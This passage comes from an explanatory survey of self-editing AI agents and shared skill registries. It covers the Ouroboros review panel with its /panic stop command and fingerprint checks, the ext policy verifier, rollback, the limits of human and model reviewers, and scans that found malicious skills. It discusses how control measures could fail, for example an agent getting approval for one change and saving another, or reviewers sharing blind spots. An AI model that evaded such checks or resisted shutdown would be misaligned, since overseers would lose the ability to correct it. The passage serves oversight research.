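Such a gate would reject an identical copy of the agent 95% of the time. Self-Harness partly avoids this by comparing total passes on each set of tasks, which lets fixes and regressions cancel out.

Testing many candidates creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent writes 20 candidates that are all exactly as good as the original, with a true success rate of 70%. Their scores on 100 tasks will still vary, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

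*1.87 × 4.6 = 8.6 points*

The winner would appear to succeed almost 79% of the time, even though nothing has improved. Running every candidate four times halves the standard error and cuts the overestimate to about 4.3 percentage points.

Repeating runs on the same test tasks doesn't help if those tasks are unusual. A fresh set of tasks deals with both problems. On average, the winner from the example would score 70% on it, and the apparent gain would disappear. This works only if the fresh tasks play no part in choosing the winner. If a developer tries the top five candidates on them and keeps the best, they have become another selection set.

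### Ouroboros: several reviewers and a stop command

In *Ouroboros*, from August 2026, the programs that start and supervise the coding agent are outside the code it edits. When the agent proposes a change, the system runs automatic checks, computes a fingerprint of the changed files, and then has a panel of models review the change. It saves the change as a new version only if enough reviewers took part, the panel approved it, and the fingerprint still matches. The fingerprint check prevents the agent from getting approval for one piece of code and saving another.

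The human operator can send a stop command, /panic, which ends all the agent's processes. The supervisor handles the command before the agent receives anything, and the agent's rules forbid any code or argument that would delay it. The agent also has no control over its spending limit. The operator chooses how thorough the review is, and in the cheaper setting no reviewer checks how a change affects the rest of the code.

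Most of the evidence comes from one deployed agent, Hope, which ran for 161 days and talked with about 3,600 people. A panel of reviewers considered 1,522 attempted self-edits, and the agent saved 1,085 changes. The panel blocked 63.5% of recent attempts, but that rate doesn't measure how many of the blocked edits were harmless or how many faulty ones got through. Users also noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent then added a check for duplicates.

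The researchers recorded no case of Hope resisting a shutdown. This is reassuring, but a deliberate attempt to defeat the controls would provide stronger evidence.

The paper's benchmark scores don't show whether the self-edits helped, because self-editing was switched off during those tests and the paper doesn't compare the agent with an earlier version of itself. The agent scored 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and the best competing agent scored 83.8%. The paper describes this lead as roughly two standard errors, but that counts the uncertainty in only one of the scores, and the lead is about 1.2 standard errors when both are counted.

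### ext: proving that a change follows the rules

Reviewers can overlook a violation, so another approach is to prove that a change obeys certain rules. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) presents a harness called ext, in which the agent writes policies for its own execution, such as when to shorten its context. A verifier must prove that each policy satisfies the specified rules before ext loads it. eBPF is a Linux feature that checks small programs before they run inside the core of the operating system.

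The proof covers only those rules. For the invoice agent, a verifier might prove that no policy can send more than 5,000 euros without approval. It couldn't check whether a 1% tolerance is acceptable unless somebody had written a rule about tolerances.

The evidence that ext improves performance is still thin. In the opening demonstration, Claude Opus 5.5 builds a social-media server once with ext and once with the ordinary Claude Code harness. Two runs can illustrate why the timing of compaction matters, but they are too few to show how often ext would help.

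### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring an old version is easy if the system saves every change separately. *Ouroboros* lets the operator restore an earlier reviewed version without a new review, which saves time in an emergency. The saved version has to record the model as well as the agent's code, because the same instructions can produce different behaviour with another model. *Ouroboros* therefore treats a switch to a new model as a change to record and audit. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, restoring the files won't fully restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

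A rollback changes what the agent will do next, but not what it has already done. When the accountant removes the 1% tolerance, the supplier still has the extra money, and three monthly reports still describe its account as correct. She has to reclaim the money and correct the reports herself. Checks have to come before any action that nobody can reverse, such as revealing bank details.

Rolling back the matching function also leaves in place any later skills built on its faulty results. If the record of origin lists the trajectories behind each skill, the accountant can suspend every skill that drew on the faulty matches and have the agent test or rewrite it. Returning the whole agent to its state three months earlier would be simpler, but would also discard the unrelated improvements made since then.

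There is little evidence on how often agents need such repairs. Li notes that benchmarks usually report an agent's final performance but little about how its library changed.

### Can reviewers keep up?

Hope attempted about nine and a half self-edits a day. If each took a person 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take more than three hours a day, and ten such agents would need four full-time reviewers. The 20 minutes is an assumption, since there is little direct evidence on how many agent-written changes a person can check carefully. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that reviewing permissions stops working at the scale on which agents work, and uses formal methods to reason about permission changes instead.

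People can focus their review on changes that could do serious harm. The accountant might read every edit that affects payments or approvals and leave a new note about a file format to automatic tests. This depends on sorting the edits correctly, and a change that looks purely technical, such as one to the matching function, can affect money.

Models can review far more changes, but their verdicts are less dependable. In one task from the *CoEvoSkills* experiments, the agent had to calculate a planet's orbital period to five decimal places. An answer that wasn't precise enough passed all 15 of the verifier's tests because they allowed an error of 1%. Later, the verifier rejected 3.24156 days because its own, less accurate method gave 3.24158. It had no way to tell whether the mistake was the agent's or its own.

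In *AgentDevel*, regressions more than doubled when the critic could read the agent's code, possibly because it began to judge the design instead of the results. The verifier in *CoEvoSkills* sees only the output, not the skill or the reasoning behind it. But a reviewer who never sees the code can't notice a dangerous line that the tests don't trigger, so the code and the results need separate reviews.

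Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of faulty edits independently, all three will miss the same edit

*0.2³ = 0.8%*

of the time. If they all share the same blind spot, the figure stays at 20%. *Ouroboros* acknowledges that its reviewers can share blind spots with the agent whose work they check.

A person can estimate how many faulty edits the reviewing models miss by reading a random sample of the edits those models approved. If the person finds no faults in a sample of 50, as many as 6% of all approved edits could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

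## What happens when agents share skills?

A skill stored as a folder is easy to copy. If the invoice agent writes a good skill for reading one bank's export file, every other customer of that bank could use it. They would also get any mistakes in it, without the trajectories that might explain them.

### How skills travel

The simplest way to share a skill is to put its folder in a code repository that other agents can read. Companies also publish catalogues of skills for their own products, so the bank itself could supply the export skill. *@skills* (2026) counted 138 skills in Amazon Web Services' official repository, 92 in Google's and 379 in Anthropic's plugin collections.

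Public registries list skills from anyone. SkillsMP indexes the skill files on GitHub. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, skills.sh lists every public skill that people install through an open command-line tool. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

The registry sizes below come from crawls in *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) and *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a public copy of the skills.sh catalogue that *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) analysed, and the community list *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*.

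| Registry | Date in 2026 | Skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 7 February | 5,705 | *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* |
| Skills.rest | 20 March | 76,115 | *OpenSkillRisk* |
| SkillsMP | 20 March | 148,155 | *OpenSkillRisk* |
| SkillsMP | 6 June | 1,640,440 | *Skills Are Not Islands* |
| skills.sh | By July | 133,149 | *From Anatomy to Smells* |

The two SkillsMP figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts downloaded skills and the second counts listings. Even so, the registry grew roughly tenfold in eleven weeks. These totals don't measure how many people use the skills. On skills.sh, 44% of skills had at least ten downloads a week.

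### Merging experience from many users

*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that improves a shared skill library using the sessions of many OpenClaw users. It records the full trajectory of each session and groups the sessions by the skill they used. If an export skill works for nine companies and fails for a tenth, comparing their sessions may reveal that only the tenth has a foreign-currency account, a difference that one company's records might never show.

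A language model reads each group and decides whether to revise the skill, create a new one or change nothing. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the results. Only versions that do better reach users the next morning.

The experiment simulated eight users over six days, using Qwen3-Max throughout. Scores rose in all four reported categories, for example from 22.7% to 34.6% in search and from 24.0% to 32.0% in safety. However, 4.6 points of the search gain and the whole safety gain followed nights when the system added no new skill, according to the log of nightly decisions. The system had retested its existing skills and got a higher score, which looks like chance variation. The experiment also didn't compare a shared library with eight separate ones, so it doesn't show that sharing caused the other gains.

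*Practice Makes Unsafe* describes SkillClaw as ungated, so users shouldn't assume that the nightly check is running. Companies would also have to remove private information before contributing sessions, since the invoice agent's tool results include bank records.

### Do public skills help?

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested public skills for software engineering. The first version of the study narrowed 84,192 skills to 49 whose effects automatic tests could check. It paired each skill with a real GitHub project and about 11 tasks, about 565 in total. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task with and without the skill.

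| Result | First version |
|---|---|
| Success without skills | 89.8% |
| Success with skills | 91.0% |
| Average gain | 1.2 points |
| Skills that made no difference to success | 39 |
| Skills that raised success | 7, by 7 to 30 points |
| Skills that lowered success | 3, by 9 to 10 points |
| Average change in token use | +10.5% |

The gain was small partly because the agent could already solve some of the tasks. For 24 of the 39 skills that made no difference, it had solved every task without help. There were also few tasks. Each of the three regressions was a single extra failure, and the overall gain was a net seven tasks.

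A revised version of the study covers 98 skills, with ten tasks per skill and four combinations of model and harness. Skills raised the average share of checks passed from 76.6% to 76.9%. The effect was statistically significant for six skills, of which four helped and two did harm. If none of the 98 skills had any effect, about five would still appear significant by chance, so some of the smaller effects may not be real.

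By contrast, curated skills raised success by 16.6 points in SkillsBench, whose organisers matched skills to specialised tasks and rejected tasks on which skills made no difference. A skill has to add something the agent would otherwise leave out. Matching the task's topic isn't enough, because Han and colleagues also wrote their tasks to suit each skill.

The most useful skill in the revised study explained how to use Viper, a library for reading a program's settings. Without the skill, agents used Viper in 20 of 40 runs and often wrote their own faulty code instead. With it, they used Viper in all 40 runs, and the share of checks passed rose by 17.7 percentage points.

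Another skill supplied templates for automated workflows. One template was relevant to a task and correct for ordinary use, but the task required files in a folder called `ci` and the template named a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template, and the number of checks passed fell from 16 to 2.

How well a skill fits an agent also depends on what the agent already does. A skill for a testing tool raised GPT-5.4 mini's score in Codex by 41 points, mainly because the agent started installing the tool before running tests. The other three combinations of model and scaffold usually installed the tool even without the skill, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

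A skill tailored to one professional role can also work poorly in another. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers developed two versions of a PDF skill, one for a role that mainly needed executive summaries and one for a role that needed data for analysis. The versions improved performance in their own roles by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but swapping them lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

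### Why one model's skill can hurt another

Skills often work with models other than the one that wrote them. In the CoEvoSkills experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave six other models the skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed. Their success rates rose by 35 to 44 percentage points, for example from 10.4% to 54.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with Opus's skills and 69.8% with its own. The test tasks were the ones Opus had used to develop the skills, as in the original experiment.

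The WikiSkill experiments by Tang and colleagues include a striking failure. The table shows Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores with skills from different models.

| Model that wrote the skills | Mathematics | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 33.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 67.5% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 73.9% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.6% | 76.6% |

Qwen-3.5-4B, a very small model, wrote mathematics skills that doubled Gemini's score, but its spreadsheet skills contained workarounds for its own weaknesses, such as using single-line Python commands to avoid errors. These skills led Gemini away from writing one complete script, which it could have done. They also split checks into many separate tool calls, which could use up Gemini's allowance before it finished the task.

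A skill can help another model more than the one that wrote it. Qwen-3.5-4B wrote document-search skills that raised Qwen-3.6-27B's score from 42.1% to 52.9% but slightly lowered its own. When working with long documents, the small model tended to lose track of the instructions and go back to its usual way of reading.

Building skills from several models' attempts may filter out such quirks. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, skills built this way scored 73.1%, compared with between 36.0% and 59.4% for skills built from one model's attempts.

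### Finding one skill among 80,000

An agent that draws on a large registry needs a separate program to shortlist the skills. In a customer story that Anthropic published, Vercel described an internal agent that could choose among about 100 skills without such a program, helped by the skills' very specific names.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRouter*, tested the search problem at a much larger scale, with 75 tasks and about 80,000 skills. Their system works in two steps:

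1. An embedding model compares the task with every skill and selects the 20 closest matches. The system calculates the skills' embeddings in advance.
2. A second model reads the task with each of the 20 skills and puts them in order.

SkillRouter ranked a needed skill first for 74.0% of tasks, compared with 68.0% for the strongest system built from standard models, which was 13 times as large. But many tasks needed several skills, and SkillRouter's top ten contained all of them only 35.3% of the time.

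Both steps use the skill's full instructions as well as its name and description. When Zheng and colleagues hid the instructions from three standard search systems, the share of tasks for which the systems ranked a needed skill first fell by 37 to 44 percentage points. The typical description had 21 words, while the instructions had 704. Two skills might both be described as "transcribe audio", but only the instructions might show that one works without an internet connection. Having a model rewrite the descriptions using the full instructions recovered much of the loss.

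Better search also raised the agents' success rate, though by less. Four models succeeded on 14.9% of tasks without skills, 25.8% with the top result from the strongest standard system, 27.6% with SkillRouter's top result, and 32.7% with the correct skills. SkillRouter therefore achieved about 71% of the gain from using the correct skills.

Finding the right skill gets harder as registries grow. When *SkillsVote* (2026) tested SkillRouter on increasingly large collections, the share of tasks for which it ranked a needed skill first fell from 84.0% to 65.3%.

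### What security scans have found

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports an early large scan of 31,132 skills from December 2025, which found high-severity problems in 5.2% of them. The true rate may have been higher, because 17.3% of the skills in the original crawl had disappeared before the researchers could examine them, and registries tend to remove malicious skills.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study that collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 most suspicious and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. The two rates measure different things. A suspicious pattern in a file doesn't prove bad intent, and running only suspicious skills can miss malicious ones that look harmless.

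In early 2026, researchers found many malicious uploads on ClawHub. *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* left out 396 skills as malicious, or 7% of the registry on 7 February, and another 1,177 as possible spam. OpenClaw has since started using VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and ClawHub labels some skills "Suspicious". Each skill's page on skills.sh shows the results of security audits by partner companies.

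### Permissions and responsibility

Even a skill that isn't malicious can give an agent instructions that lead to serious mistakes. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026. Half showed signs that they could run system commands, 31% that they could send data over the network, and 13% that they could use passwords or other credentials. Many useful skills need such abilities, but users can rarely see which ones a skill has before they install it.

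The SKILL.md format has an optional field for listing tools, but the field doesn't limit what a skill can do. In at least one major agent, it only removes the requests for confirmation before those tools run. In a set of 6,061 skills, 770 had the field filled in, and 59% of those left out some of what their files could do. Phone app developers, by contrast, have tended to request too much access because the phone blocks anything an app hasn't requested.

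Effective limits therefore have to come from the harness or the operating system. For example, the invoice agent could run a downloaded export reader with access to one file but not to the internet or the payment service.

Users also need to know where a skill came from. A digital signature could show who released a version and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the skill was safe or useful. The original source can become unavailable. *Skills Are Not Islands* could not retrieve about one in eight of the skills listed on SkillsMP, often because the link was broken or the repository had become private.

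Updates create another problem, because a security check covers only the version somebody examined. The company could save a fingerprint of the approved files and block any update until the accountant or a technician had reviewed it. This would also delay useful fixes, such as one that lets the skill read a new bank format.

Liability is harder to settle. Suppose SkillClaw revises the export skill using other companies' sessions, and the new version makes the invoice agent pay a supplier twice. The original author, the operator of the shared library and the company that allowed automatic updates all contributed to the loss. A contract could assign responsibility for a skill supplied by the bank, but the company might have nobody to claim against if an anonymous author had published the skill for free. There is little research on who should be liable for such updates.

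### Do downloads show which skills are useful?

Install counts are weak evidence of usefulness because people install a skill before they know how well it works. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes continuing attempts to inflate these counts and the rules for removing the fake installs. The company also has to combine the counts when one skill appears under several names.

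Popularity doesn't guarantee safety either. In an undated scan of ClawHub's 50 most downloaded skills, Rotifer found that a third were labeled "Suspicious" and two of the top ten had been taken down. GitHub stars are even less informative, because they apply to a whole repository, which may contain hundreds of skills.

Registries could instead publish results with and without each skill, along with the model and harness used. Users would still need to test a skill on their own work, because the effects varied so much in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. Before installing an invoice skill, the accountant could have the agent reconcile several past months with and without it, then compare the errors and the cost.
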